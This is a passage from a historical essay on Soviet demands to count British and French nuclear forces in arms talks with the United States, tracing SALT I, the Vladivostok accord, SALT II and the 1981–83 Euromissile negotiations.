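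Britain's argument from ownership depended on the force being British in more than name, which many people doubted. In October 1982 John Nott, the defence secretary, urged Thatcher to launch a British arms control initiative so that the government would no longer look to the public like "the creature of the Americans".

Britain relied on the United States for missiles, but it could act alone in a crisis. Schroeder reports that it kept its own set of targets for that case, separate from those that an American staff at Strategic Air Command allocated under NATO plans. If the United States had stopped supplying missiles, the British force would have weakened over years, which would not have helped a Soviet leader who had to guess what a prime minister might do during a crisis.

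An arms treaty, however, covers forces for years, and over that time Britain depended heavily on American decisions. Washington could not have ordered Britain to scrap its submarines, but it could have refused to sell the next missile to put in them. Thatcher understood this, and in November 1986 she sought fresh public assurances from Reagan about the supply of Trident. The claim that the United States could not bargain with allied weapons was therefore less true of Britain than of France.

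American officials also praised the British force in ways that helped the Soviet case. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, reported to Congress that Britain's choice of Trident made the United States more secure, as well as Britain and the other allies. If so, a Soviet planner had some reason to count Trident on the American side. Only a British prime minister could still have decided to fire it, so it is probably fairest to say that Britain had an independent force whose future depended on the United States.

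Keeping the British deterrent out of the talks somewhat limited the British government's diplomatic freedom. Thatcher and her officials disliked the zero option because they wanted at least some American missiles in Europe. Barton concludes that she supported it in public partly in return for American protection of the British deterrent, while hoping it would never come about.

### Paris and control of the French force

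France had no such obligation to Washington. In his speech to the UN General Assembly on 28 September 1983, the day after Thatcher's letter, Mitterrand defended the French position without relying on NATO's (United Nations, *General Assembly, 38th session*, 1983). He said that France's loyalty to the alliance did not affect the autonomy of its nuclear force, and that its 98 warheads, against 8,000 to 9,000 for each superpower, were enough to deter an attack but too few for any other purpose.

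Mitterrand also objected to comparing the French force with the SS-20. The superpowers had intermediate-range missiles in addition to their huge strategic arsenals, whereas France had only one force and depended on it for survival. He found it paradoxical that the Americans and Russians should discuss French submarine missiles at a conference without France, but not their own, which were far more numerous.

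The superpowers had left their own submarine missiles to START, so when Moscow asked to count French submarines in the INF talks, it was asking for a broader count of French weapons than of American or Soviet ones. This is a strong objection to counting them there, but it does not explain why France should also stay out of START. Mitterrand defended that position by appealing to French independence.

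Moscow had promised that counting the French force would not reduce it, and Mitterrand said he was prepared to believe this, but he worried that other governments would gain control over its modernisation. This could have happened under Andropov's May 1983 offer to match British and French warheads instead of missiles. Schroeder cites an estimate that the warheads on French submarine missiles would rise from 80 in 1983 to 592 in 1996. Matching the additional 512 would have allowed the Soviet Union about 170 more SS-20s. Many of those could have been within range of West Germany, which would have given the West German government a reason to ask France to build fewer warheads.

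Such a treaty would have placed no legal limit on France, and a French president could have ignored the complaints, as de Gaulle had ignored McNamara's. But each improvement to the French force would have visibly left France's neighbours worse off. Mitterrand told the General Assembly that France did not want responsibility for upsetting the world balance, but a rule that tied Soviet missiles to French ones would have made France partly responsible.

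The same reasoning would apply to Britain once it had Trident, and it is a better reply to Andropov's assurance to Thatcher than her own letter was. Counting the missiles would have done no damage in 1983, but it would have in the 1990s, when Britain and France expected to have several times as many warheads.

French independence was also ambiguous. Charles Hernu, the defence minister, said in 1983 that France obeyed all the rules of the Atlantic alliance, and an earlier prime minister, Raymond Barre, had suggested that the French deterrent could cover neighbouring and allied countries. Soviet writers quoted such remarks as proof that the force belonged to the Western side. Robbin Laird, an American specialist on the French force, thought that France had another reason to resist counting, because it would have had to acknowledge that its weapons did more than protect its own vital interests.

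When Andropov made his offer on warheads in the spring of 1983, Mitterrand rejected it. "This Soviet demand is very old," he said, according to Time's *Diplomacy*. "I will remain deaf." The French government repeated its case at home that autumn. Mauroy (1983) set out the French position on the missile crisis to the country's defence institute in *Allocution de Pierre Mauroy sur la défense de la France*, and Mitterrand (1983) discussed France's absence from Geneva on television in November in *Déclaration de François Mitterrand sur la crise des euromissiles*.

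### The conditions for joining later

Neither Britain nor France ruled out arms control for ever. Sir Geoffrey Howe, the British foreign secretary, set out Britain's conditions to the General Assembly in September 1983, and Thatcher and Luce repeated them almost word for word. Mitterrand set out France's conditions in a speech to the Assembly.

| | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|
| Superpower arsenals | Very substantial cuts in American and Soviet strategic weapons | An end to the fundamental difference in type and number between the two largest arsenals and the others |
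| Defences | No significant change in Soviet defences | An end to the race in anti-missile, anti-submarine and anti-satellite weapons |
| Other weapons | No condition | A correction of the conventional imbalance, especially in Europe, and a ban on chemical and biological weapons |
| What would follow | A review of how Britain could best contribute | A debate among the five nuclear powers on a permanent limit to their strategic forces |

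The condition on defences follows from the idea of a minimum force. If the Soviet Union built better defences around Moscow, Britain and France would need more warheads to do the same damage, and a limit might leave them with too few. France included anti-submarine weapons because most of its missiles were at sea. Its condition also applied to the United States, where Reagan had announced a large missile defence programme in March 1983. The French feared it would provoke the Soviet Union into building more defences of its own.

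France set harder terms than Britain. Even if the superpowers had cut their nuclear arsenals deeply, France could still have cited the number of Soviet tanks in Europe as a reason to stay out of talks. Britain asked for less, but it promised only to review its position, which it could then have left unchanged. France named the negotiation it might enter, though that negotiation would also have needed China's agreement.

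By setting these conditions, both governments accepted that their forces might one day be large enough to matter to a treaty. Thatcher told Time in June 1983 that British weapons might in some circumstances "have to be counted" after massive superpower cuts. This is hard to reconcile with Eagleburger's "deep principle". An objection that a two-party treaty should cover only the two parties' weapons would apply whatever the size of the allied forces, while an objection that those forces were too small would weaken with every American and Soviet cut and every new British or French warhead.

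Some Americans drew that conclusion early. On 29 September 1983, the day after Mitterrand's speech, Vice-President George Bush said that negotiators would have to address the British and French forces at some point. Scientific American's *The Strategic Nuclear Forces of Britain and France* (1986) warned that the two forces could more than quadruple by 1995 and suggested that both superpowers might gain from including them in future talks. Schroeder records another American argument for inclusion, that hasty British or French use of nuclear weapons could drag the United States into a nuclear war. Counting the weapons would not have reduced that danger, because it would not have changed who could fire them.

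Neither London nor Paris said how large the superpowers' cuts would have to be. Halving the Soviet Union's 2,715 strategic missiles and bombers would have raised Britain's 64 missiles from 2.4 to 4.7 per cent of the Soviet total. In 1986 Nitze, by then Reagan's adviser on arms control, suggested that Britain and France would join multilateral talks once the superpowers had halved their strategic arsenals. Both governments strongly opposed the idea.

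## SALT, 1969–1979: uncounted forces under high ceilings

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over British and French weapons throughout SALT but still reached agreements in 1972, 1974 and 1979. They set the limits high enough that neither had to give up many weapons it wanted, and each government could explain the numbers in its own way. Moscow received concessions in return for signing, but never a stated allowance for the British and French forces.

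### Forward-based systems

For most of the decade, Soviet officials raised their complaint about allied missiles together with a larger one about American forward-based systems. Zubenko reports that they had in mind about 7,000 tactical nuclear warheads in Europe and the missile submarines that the United States ran from Rota, Spain, and Holy Loch, Scotland. Both complaints followed from the Soviet definition of a strategic weapon.

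American officials doubted that Moscow was sincerely worried, and argued that the forward-based systems could not do irreparable damage to the Soviet Union. Raymond Garthoff, a historian who had served on the American SALT delegation, wrote that Washington later came to see merit in the Soviet argument. But by then the Soviet Union had more tactical weapons than the United States.

The Soviet complaints about American forward-based systems and about British and French forces were linked, and this affected the bargaining. The United States could close a base or withdraw its own aircraft, but it could not limit a French submarine. A concession on American bases could therefore answer the Soviet complaint without mentioning Britain and France. The link also hurt Moscow, because its claim about the allies became much weaker whenever it set aside the issue of forward-based systems.

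### Semenov's statement of 17 May 1972

Nine days before the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Interim Agreement, SALT I's five-year freeze on launchers, the chief Soviet negotiator, Semenov, read out a "Statement of the Soviet Side". He said that the Soviet Union agreed to the United States and its NATO allies having up to 50 modern missile submarines with up to 800 launchers, and he specified how many of these were American. FAS's *Interim Agreement* (1972), a copy of the text published by the Federation of American Scientists, includes the full statement.

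| | Submarines | Launchers |
|---|---|---|
| NATO total in Semenov's statement | 50 | 800 |
| American part | 41 | 656 |
| Left for Britain and France | 9 | 144 |

Britain had four submarines and France was planning five, each with 16 launchers, for a total of nine submarines and 144 launchers. Only one French boat was in service in 1972, so Semenov was accepting in advance the fleet France would have by the early 1980s.

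The second half of his statement, in which he claimed the right to match any further allied submarines, was stricter because it counted from the boats "operational or under construction" on the day of signature. France did not start building its fifth submarine until 1974, so, read literally, this half set the threshold at eight allied boats, while the total of 50 left room for nine.

Semenov's total was also hard to reconcile with the agreement itself, which let the United States go up to 44 submarines and 710 launchers if it retired 54 old land-based Titan missiles. With nine allied boats, NATO would then have had 53 submarines and 854 launchers. His total was correct only if the United States stayed at 41 submarines, as Nixon had privately told Brezhnev it would. At Vladivostok in 1974, according to the State Department's record, Kissinger offered Brezhnev a letter on another subject "just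 as we did as regards the 54 Titans". A month earlier, in a conversation released by the Ford Library, Kissinger had said of the arrangement with Nixon, "we had the right, but we didn't exercise it".

Gerard Smith replied to Semenov on 24 May that the United States "does not accept the validity of the considerations in that statement". On 26 May, the day of the signing, Semenov read his statement again and Smith repeated his rejection.

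Both sides could sign because neither side's statement bound the other side. Semenov had stated for the record a Soviet reason for building more submarines later, and Smith had stated that the United States would not recognise it. The agreement was to last only five years, and Article VII provided that its terms would not prejudice later negotiations. Either side could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events jeopardised its supreme interests.

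Britain built no missile submarines during the agreement's five-year term, and France's fifth entered service only in 1980, after the term had ended. Moscow and Washington therefore never had to decide whether the right that Semenov claimed existed. If Britain or France had built faster, Moscow might have launched extra submarines and cited Semenov, and Washington would have called this a violation.

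### The Soviet lead in launchers

SALT I gave the Soviet Union higher limits than the United States, so Washington may have quietly granted the compensation it refused in public. The agreement allowed 950 Soviet submarine launchers and 710 American ones. Because the United States had promised to stay at 656, the real gap was 294, about twice the 144 launchers that Semenov had attributed to Britain and France. By his count, the Soviet Union could have had 150 more submarine launchers than all of NATO.

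Semenov said the limits "only partially" compensated for the imbalance, and he wanted later talks to deal above all with closing American submarine bases abroad. Submarines sailing from Spain or Scotland reached their patrol areas sooner than those sailing from Soviet ports, so a smaller American fleet could keep as many boats within range.

The Americans had other reasons for accepting the gap. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), American briefing notes from the month of the signing, put Soviet production at eight or nine missile submarines a year. At that rate, five years without an agreement would have meant 40 or more new Soviet submarines. The United States was fitting MIRVs to its existing submarines, but it had no new ones under way and could not launch any before 1978 or 1979. Soviet ICBMs had also risen from around 1,000 to around 1,500 during the talks, according to FAS's *SALT 1*,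 while the United States was building no more silos.

The Soviet allowance was also less generous than it looks. Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* notes that the Soviet Union could go from 740 submarine launchers to 950 only by scrapping an equal number of older launchers. Its total on land and at sea would stay at 2,358, against 1,710 for the United States. That gap of 648 was more than four times the British and French submarine force, so the allied missiles cannot have been the main reason for it. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* notes that the agreement also did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on each missile. The United States was ahead in both.

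Two years later, the people who had made the agreement disagreed about the reason for the gap in launchers. In Moscow on 25 October 1974, Gromyko complained that the new American proposals would remove the numerical advantage the Soviet Union held as compensation. If Washington had taken forward bases and third countries into account in the first agreement, he asked, "why not now?" Kissinger replied that the United States had granted the advantage because the agreement was provisional. "Not only because of that," said Gromyko. Kissinger then added that the United States had multiple warheads at the time, while the Soviet Union had only single ones. Brezhnev agreed that this was "exactly why" the Soviet Union had been given more launchers.

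Brezhnev then said he had learned about the American MIRVs only after signing. Kissinger did not believe him, because the programme was in the published American budget. In another conversation, also in the State Department's records, Brezhnev said that Moscow had signed although it was behind in multiple warheads, and attributed the decision to "the most humane goal".

The gap between the American and Soviet limits mostly reflected what each side had been building, and Washington probably did not intend any of it as compensation for British and French submarines. But the agreement gave no reason for the numbers, so Gromyko could treat them as compensation, which made it easier for Moscow to sign in 1972. That reading also made the next agreement harder to reach, because Moscow would see any move to equal totals as taking back something it had already won.

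American politics required such a move. When Congress approved the Interim Agreement in September 1972, it adopted an amendment by Senator Henry Jackson asking that a future treaty not leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union. The next treaty therefore could not repeat the Interim Agreement's unexplained gap between the two sides' limits.

### The road to Vladivostok

Both governments wanted an early success. According to a summit study held by the Reagan Library, Ford, Kissinger and Gromyko agreed in September 1974 to aim for progress in October, so that Ford and Brezhnev could announce an "agreement in principle" at Vladivostok. Kissinger took a proposal for equal totals to Moscow. The offers then changed as follows, with ICBMs, submarine missiles and long-range bombers counted together.

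| Proposal | Limit for the United States | Limit for the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| American, 25 October | 2,350 in 1982, falling to 2,200 by the end of 1983 | The same |
| Brezhnev, 25 October | 2,000 | 2,400 |
| Brezhnev, end of October | 2,200, reaching 2,400 by the end of 1985 | 2,400 |
| American, November | 2,200 until the end of 1983, then up to 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Agreed at Vladivostok | 2,400 | 2,400 |

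Brezhnev explained his first gap, of 400, only by "all the factors known to you". When the talks resumed that evening, he began by objecting that the American limit of 2,200 would force the Soviet Union to scrap more land-based missiles, on top of those it was already due to scrap to make room for new submarines. He then said that this was "not even to mention" third countries such as Britain, or the forward bases.

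Gromyko pressed the point about allies harder, though he was unsure of the facts. He told Kissinger that Britain had two or three missile submarines at the time of the first agreement and now had five or six. Kissinger correctly replied that it had four, with 64 missiles. Gromyko repeated his figure and asked how many launchers the submarines carried. He also said that a gap of 400 was "less than enough". If he had been trying to offset a particular number of allied missiles, he would presumably have known the number.

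Kissinger conceded that evening that the argument about Britain and France had some validity. But he called a gap of 400 "out of the question" and said China and India were equally dangerous to both superpowers. When Dobrynin insisted that "the problem is still third countries", Kissinger put the British and French total at 112 missiles, which matches the number carried by four British submarines and three French ones. By the end of the session they were discussing a gap of 200.

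The next afternoon Brezhnev was much less interested in the exact figures. While trying to persuade Kissinger that the two countries should defend each other against nuclear attack, he complained about haggling over 20, 100 or 200 rockets. "What are 100 rockets when we have thousands?" he asked, according to the White House's record. He was arguing for the defence proposal, so the remark does not prove that he thought the allied missiles unimportant. In the same conversation he pointed out that his allies had no nuclear weapons, "though yours do". But with 2,400 launchers and bombers on each side, the 112 missiles were easier to set aside because they were less than five per cent of either total.

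### What Brezhnev dropped and what he got

At Vladivostok on 23 November, Brezhnev first offered equal totals on paper if Ford gave him a private letter promising not to use the last 200 until the end of 1985. Kissinger refused, saying that a letter might not bind the next president, especially if Congress did not know about it, and that it would be "extremely dangerous" in the political climate of the time. Jackson had attacked him that June over the private understandings attached to SALT I.

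Gromyko then listed the weapons that the Soviet public would ask about, including the British and French ones. Ford responded by offering to give up the submarine base at Rota in 1984, which he thought "would meet some of the problems Mr. Gromyko referred to". This is the only concession in the State Department's record of the meeting that an American offered directly in answer to the Soviet list.

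The concession gave up fairly little. Kissinger had told Gromyko in October that by 1980 missiles would fly so far that the location of submarine bases would hardly matter. American missile submarines left Rota in 1979, under a treaty with Spain.

After a break, Brezhnev proposed a limit of 2,400 launchers and bombers for each side, of which up to 1,320 could be missiles with MIRVs. His proposal did not include a letter. He had given up the gap, the only part of the Soviet position that would have compensated for allied forces. Forward-based systems also stayed outside the agreement.

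Kissinger then asked what had happened to the limit on heavy missiles. The United States had wanted the Soviet Union to put MIRVs on no more than 180 of them. These missiles, the SS-18s, were much larger than any the United States was building and could carry more warheads. Gromyko answered that this limit had been discussed "in the context of the differential of 200 launchers". He meant that once the Soviet Union gave up its 200 extra launchers, it no longer had to accept a limit on heavy missiles.

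Ford seems to have accepted the connection. When Gromyko called the loss of the 200 an "enormous concession", Ford replied that the United States had abandoned its limit on heavy missiles with MIRVs. The next morning he tried to recover part of that limit by offering to ban missiles with a range of more than 3,000 km from American bombers if the Soviet Union put MIRVs on no more than 200 heavy missiles. Dobrynin argued for accepting, but Gromyko told Brezhnev that any such limit was out of the question, and Brezhnev refused.

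This exchange is the best evidence that Moscow received something for dropping its claim. Sonnenfeldt's briefing paper had reported that Brezhnev cited the allied submarine missiles to justify the 200 extra launchers. Brezhnev gave up those launchers, and in return the United States gave up its limit on the largest Soviet missiles.

Kissinger thought Ford's proposed limit of 200 heavy missiles with MIRVs made no strategic difference. He offered to bet "any amount" that the Soviet Union would never exceed it, but it later deployed 308 SS-18s, most of them with up to ten warheads. The 108 missiles above the proposed limit could carry more than 1,000 warheads, whereas British and French submarine missiles carried 272 in 1983. The Soviet Union's net gain was smaller, because each heavy missile with MIRVs counted toward the overall limit of 1,320 and could have been replaced by a lighter missile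 with MIRVs. Even so, the right to fit MIRVs to every heavy missile was probably worth more to the Soviet military than 200 extra launchers of an older type.

The rest of the bargain suited both sides' plans. According to the briefing paper, the limit of 1,320 covered everything the United States planned for its Trident, Poseidon and Minuteman missiles. It also allowed the Soviet Union, which had barely begun to deploy MIRVs, to catch up. Brezhnev had remarked in October that outsiders would see an old agreement replaced by one with higher ceilings.

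The British Government welcomed the result. A confidential draft from early 1975 shows relief that the agreement would affect neither American nuclear forces in Europe nor "the nuclear forces of third parties".

### The Backfire bomber

The Vladivostok accord was supposed to lead to a treaty within months, but the treaty took more than four years. When the talks resumed in January 1975, Kissinger told Ford that four major issues remained, including how to verify the limits on MIRVs and what to do about cruise missiles (Kissinger, 1975, *Meeting of the National Security Council*). The Soviet bomber that NATO called the Backfire soon became another issue.

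American analysts estimated the range of the Soviet Backfire bomber at about 7,000 km, enough to reach the United States if it refuelled in the air. Washington therefore wanted to count it as a strategic weapon. Moscow replied that it was a medium-range aircraft for use in Europe and Asia.

Each government's position on the Soviet Backfire bomber contradicted its own definition of a strategic weapon. Moscow usually classified weapons by what they could hit, which made the Backfire strategic. Washington had said that aircraft meant for a war in Europe did not belong in SALT, even if they could reach Soviet cities, and that rule would have excluded the Backfire. An obvious compromise was for each side to leave the other's disputed aircraft out of the count.

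Something like this happened, though no document in the American record describes it as a trade. According to testimony Zubenko quotes from the Senate's 1979 SALT II hearings, Kissinger barely raised the Backfire at Vladivostok because the United States had "a superiority of over 500 forward-based systems in Europe". The testimony also cited the "substantial forces" of Britain and France. On this account, Washington considered the allied missiles when deciding how hard to press Moscow, even though it refused to include them in the treaty.

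The later bargaining fits the same pattern. After a compromise on bombers and cruise missiles collapsed in 1976, Moscow again raised forward-based systems and the British and French arsenals. Zubenko finds that Moscow said much less about them once the two sides had settled the Backfire question. Moscow may have been using the complaint as leverage, but a simpler explanation also fits the timing. It may have thought the Backfire was an adequate answer to NATO's nuclear forces in Europe and stopped complaining once it could keep the aircraft.

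In the end the Backfire stayed outside the ceilings. At the Vienna summit in June 1979, Brezhnev gave Carter a written statement that the Soviet Union would not give the aircraft the ability to strike the United States, including by refuelling in the air, and would not build it any faster. He confirmed that the Soviet Union was building no more than 30 a year. The West Germans, who had pressed Washington to limit the Backfire, were unhappy because these promises protected only American territory.

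### Non-circumvention and the Trident sale

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty gave Moscow a precedent for the ban it wanted on American transfers to allies. Both sides had promised not to transfer missile defences to other states, and the agreed interpretations, which the Aerospace Corporation reproduces, extended the promise to technical descriptions and blueprints. But the American delegation had said at the time that the promise set no precedent for offensive weapons.

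In SALT II the United States refused a ban on transfers but accepted a non-circumvention clause. Under Article XII, each side agreed not to circumvent the treaty "through any other state or states, or in any other manner". The article did not define circumvention.

This worried the British. In January 1979 the prime minister, James Callaghan, had sounded out Carter about buying the Trident C4 to replace Polaris. The C4 carried MIRVs, and SALT II limited missiles of that type. If the United States sold Britain 64 of them, they would not count against the American ceiling, and Moscow could argue that Washington had used Britain to put extra missiles to sea. Other allies feared for their access to cruise missile technology, because a protocol to the treaty restricted some cruise missiles until the end of 1981.

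On 29 June 1979, eleven days after the signing, Washington formally assured the North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, that the clause would not affect existing cooperation or rule out help with modernisation. It said that during the talks it had rejected a ban on transfers, and that it would consider each request on its merits, even for weapons of a type that the treaty limited.

The assurance was only the American interpretation. The Soviet Union had not agreed to it and could have challenged the Trident sale as circumvention, but SALT II never entered into force. Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on the treaty in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Britain arranged to buy Trident that July.

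As with the unilateral statements of 1972, the two governments had agreed on wording that each could interpret in its own way. But unlike Semenov's claim, which was outside the agreement, Article XII was part of the treaty. If the treaty had come into force, Moscow could have cited the article against the sale, though it did not clearly forbid the sale.

### Bought off or postponed?

Zubenko concludes that the Soviet Union took the British and French arsenals into account when it negotiated ceilings with the United States. On this reading, Moscow accepted ceilings high enough to let it counter those arsenals too, so it no longer needed to mention them.

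An equal ceiling cannot compensate one side for uncounted forces, because raising it allows both sides the same number of extra launchers. A ceiling of 2,400 would have favoured the Soviet Union only if the United States chose not to build up to it. There was some reason to expect that, since Kissinger had said that the last 200 American weapons would be poor ones. When the two governments exchanged figures in June 1979, the Soviet Union had 2,504 launchers and bombers and the United States had 2,283, including bombers in storage. But SALT II also required both sides to come down to 2,250 by the end of 1981. The Soviet Union would have had to scrap about 250 weapons and the United States about 30, which would have closed the gap.

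If Moscow was compensated, it was mainly outside the totals, through the freedom to put MIRVs on all its heavy missiles and to keep the Backfire. The MIRV concession is clearly linked to the 200 launchers that Brezhnev gave up. The case for counting the Backfire as compensation rests on later testimony and the timing of Soviet complaints.

Neither concession settled the matter, because Moscow never withdrew its claim. Semenov had said in 1972 that later talks should resolve it, and in 1974 Gromyko said the first agreement had recognised it. At Vienna in 1979, Brezhnev warned that the next round would have to include Britain and France. The evidence best fits the reading that the Soviet Union accepted each concession in exchange for a single agreement and kept the claim for the next negotiation.

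Brezhnev's warning also came just as the claim was about to matter more. In a joint statement at Vienna, he and Carter committed their governments to seek "significant and substantial reductions" in strategic weapons and left each side free to raise any issue. Britain and France had made no such commitment, and both planned to add warheads.

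## The Euromissile talks, 1981–1983: did the demand prevent an agreement?

The United States and the Soviet Union began talks on intermediate-range weapons in Geneva on 30 November 1981, two years before NATO was due to station new American missiles in Europe. Soviet negotiators walked out on 23 November 1983, as the missiles were arriving. For most of that time Moscow insisted on counting British and French missiles, and Washington refused. Yet the two chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, twice discussed deals that left those missiles out, and both failed.

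The main offers differed in what they counted as well as in how much they allowed.

| Offer | Unit | Soviet Union keeps | United States keeps | British and French forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American zero option, November 1981 | Land-based missiles, worldwide | 0 | 0 | Left out |
| Soviet ceiling, 1982 | Missiles and aircraft in or meant for Europe | 300 | Under 50, with no new missiles | Counted on the Western side |
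| Nitze–Kvitsinsky formula, July 1982 | Launchers | 75 in Europe, 90 in Asia | 75, for cruise missiles only | Left out |
| Andropov, December 1982 | Missiles in Europe, with a separate limit on aircraft | 162 | 0 | Counted |
| American interim offer, March 1983 | Warheads, worldwide | Same as the United States | Same as the Soviet Union | Left out |
| Andropov, May 1983 | Missiles and warheads in Europe | Equal to Britain and France; no figure given | 0 | Counted |
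| Andropov, October 1983 | SS-20s in Europe | About 140 | 0 | Counted |
| American offer, November 1983 | Warheads, worldwide | 420 | 420 | Left out |
| Botanic Garden message, November 1983 | Warheads, with each side cutting 572 | About 120 SS-20s in Europe | 0 | Set aside for the time being |

### Zero and 300

Reagan adopted the zero option in a directive of 16 November 1981, *Theater Nuclear Forces (Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces)* (White House, 1981). It required the Soviet Union to give up its SS-20s and its older SS-4s and SS-5s. Gellner's *U.S.-Soviet Negotiations to Limit Intermediate-Range Nuclear Weapons* (1982) reported that many officials in NATO countries doubted Moscow would accept. Moscow would have been trading more than 600 existing missiles, with about 1,200 warheads, for 572 American missiles that did not yet exist.

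Some of the American officials behind the zero option expected Moscow to refuse it. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, told the National Security Council in October 1981 that the Soviets would "certainly reject" it and that the United States would look good either way, according to *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, a chapter in a biography of Nitze. In ADST's *Paul Nitze and a Walk in the Woods* (2016), a collection of diplomats' oral histories, a former official recalled that people saw the proposal as an attempt to sabotage the talks. Nitze did not expect the talks to end at zero either, but he thought it was a good place to start.

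The zero option did not cover British or French weapons. If Moscow had accepted it, the Soviet Union would have had no land-based missiles of this class, while Britain and France would have kept their 162 missiles. Andropov raised this point in an interview with the West German magazine *Der Spiegel*, which the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations circulated there in *Letter dated 27 April 1983 from the Permanent Representative* (Troyanovsky, 1983). Andropov said he was willing to accept the Western description of the British and French missiles as a deterrent, but asked why the Soviet Union should not then have a deterrent "exactly equal in size". He added that the West wanted to leave his country "disarmed" in the face of those missiles. That was an exaggeration, because the Soviet Union would still have had thousands of strategic warheads and could have aimed some at London and Paris.

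Moscow proposed a ceiling of 300 missiles and aircraft for each side by 1990, with British and French forces counted on the Western side. When the talks opened, Time's *As anxious Europe watches, the U.S. and U.S.S.R. begin serious arms talks* put those forces at about 250 missiles and planes. A Soviet diplomat told the magazine that if Poland or Hungary had nuclear weapons, the Americans "would insist on counting them".

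Counting British and French forces left the United States with about 50 places under the ceiling in the Soviet proposal, so it would have had to withdraw most of its nuclear-capable aircraft from Europe. It would also have had to cancel its new missiles, because another part of the proposal banned them outright, as Time's *Playing Nuclear Poker* explained. Nitze replied with a draft treaty that limited only American and Soviet forces, and the formal talks made little progress in 1982.

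### The walk in the woods

In mid-July 1982, Nitze and Kvitsinsky went for a private walk outside Geneva. Nitze showed Kvitsinsky four papers he had prepared without clearing them with the White House or the State Department. The last paper listed 15 elements of a possible compromise.

Under this formula, the Soviet Union would have kept 75 SS-20s in Europe and 90 in Asia. The United States would have deployed 75 cruise missile launchers, each holding four missiles, and given up the Pershing II. According to *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, one of the papers was based on the assumption that Washington would consider including British and French forces or compensating for them. The terms themselves did neither, since they gave each superpower the same number of launchers in Europe.

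*Soviet-American and Soviet-Chinese Relations under Y.V. Andropov* argues that the formula was good for Moscow even if British and French missiles are added to the American side. The 165 SS-20s would have carried 495 warheads. The study compares these with 462 Western warheads, of which 300 were American and 162 British and French. But this comparison includes the SS-20s in Asia and counts only one warhead on each British Polaris missile, which carried three. Counting all three raises the Western total to 590. In Europe alone, the Soviet Union would have had 75 launchers with 225 warheads, and the three Western powers would have had 237 launchers.

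In his memoirs, which the same study summarises, Kvitsinsky attributed Moscow's rejection of the formula to the SS-20 programme rather than to the British and French missiles, although Moscow had objected to much smaller gaps than this. He reported the idea to Andropov, then a senior party secretary, who seemed interested and asked for a study of how to reply. After speaking to the military, however, Andropov called Kvitsinsky "naïve". The marshals and the head of the arms industry opposed the plan, and the Politburo never discussed it. Kvitsinsky concluded that his superiors would rather let the Americans deploy their missiles than stop producing SS-20s.

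Washington also rejected the formula. Richard Boverie, the National Security Council's director for arms control, wrote that Nitze had "strayed way off the reservation". In a directive of 15 September, the White House's *Private INF Exchange* (1982), Reagan refused to give up the Pershing II, a fast ballistic missile, and be left with only slower cruise missiles while the Soviet Union kept the SS-20. The directive did not mention Britain or France. Edward Rowny, who led the American delegation in START, recalled in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that Moscow had turned the plan down before Washington did, and that he was "greatly relieved".

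So neither government is known to have rejected the formula because of British and French missiles. But the formula was never an official offer, and Moscow might have brought up the missiles again if the two sides had begun drafting a treaty.

### Why 162 left the United States with nothing

Andropov made his first major offer as Soviet leader in a speech on 21 December 1982, published in Moscow as *Sixtieth Anniversary of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1983). He said the Soviet Union would keep as many missiles in Europe as Britain and France had, "and not a single one more". He did not give the number in the speech, but in the *Der Spiegel* interview he put it at 162.

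That figure is correct for early 1983: 64 British submarine missiles, 80 French ones and 18 French missiles in silos.

Andropov's offer was less new than it seemed, because it kept the ceiling of 300 and divided it into separate limits for missiles and aircraft. According to the interview, each side would have been allowed 138 medium-range aircraft as well as the 162 missiles, for a total of 300. If Moscow still put British and French forces at about 250, of which 162 were missiles, the other 88 were aircraft. The United States would then have had no missiles and 50 aircraft, which is what the earlier proposal allowed it.

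The new limit did require the Soviet Union to scrap or move some of its best missiles. Time reported in May 1983 that the Soviets had 243 SS-20s aimed at Western Europe, so they would have had to remove 81 of them, along with their older SS-4s and SS-5s. At first they could have met the limit by moving the SS-20s east of the Urals, but trains could have brought the missiles back within range in a day. Andropov answered that objection in his August letter to Thatcher by promising to destroy the surplus missiles.

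If both camps have the same ceiling and the allied forces count toward the Western one, the United States can have only the ceiling minus the allied forces. Under this offer, that left no room for American missiles. At Vladivostok in 1974, by contrast, the ceiling was 2,400, and Kissinger put the British and French submarine missiles at 112. Counting them would have left the United States with 2,288 missiles and bombers. In June 1979 it declared 2,283, including bombers in storage, so it could have accepted the Soviet demand without scrapping any of them.

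In 1982, however, Andropov proposed a ceiling equal to the British and French forces, so subtracting those forces left the United States with zero missiles. The third-party share (British and French forces divided by the ceiling) was 100 per cent under his offer, compared with less than 5 per cent at Vladivostok. If the British and French total had changed, the number of Soviet missiles would have changed too, while the American number stayed at zero. Andropov promised that if Britain and France reduced their missiles, the Soviet Union would remove as many of its own.

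Kissinger had been willing to concede 200 launchers in 1974 because he thought the last 200 American weapons would be poor ones. Accepting Andropov's offer, by contrast, would have cancelled all 572 missiles that NATO had decided in 1979 to deploy. Lord Belstead, a British minister, told the House of Lords the day after Andropov's speech that this would give the Soviet Union a monopoly of intermediate-range missiles in Europe (Hansard, 1982). Britain and France would have kept their own missiles, but they regarded these as strategic weapons of last resort. Britain had committed its missile submarines to the defence of NATO, though it could withdraw them if its supreme national interests were at stake. France had made no such commitment.

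Moscow could have demanded compensation for British and French forces without barring new American missiles from Europe. For example, it could have let the Americans deploy 100 missiles and asked for 262 of its own, with the extra 162 offsetting the allied forces. Washington would have objected to the compensation, but 262 would have been enough for Moscow to keep every SS-20 it had in range of Western Europe. Instead, all of Andropov's offers combined the claim about allied missiles with a ban on new American ones.

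### Launchers, warheads and the 1990s

Western governments complained that equal numbers of missiles would give the Soviet Union more warheads, because each SS-20 carried three. Andropov responded in May 1983 at a reception for the East German leader, Erich Honecker. Time reported that he offered equal numbers of both missiles and warheads, with "due account" of the British and French forces. Reagan called the offer encouraging, but the State Department said British and French weapons would stay out of the talks.

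How much Moscow was giving up depended on how the two sides counted British and French warheads. The table shows how many three-warhead SS-20s the Soviet Union could have kept under each method.

| What is counted in 1983 | British and French total | SS-20s allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles | 162 | 162 |
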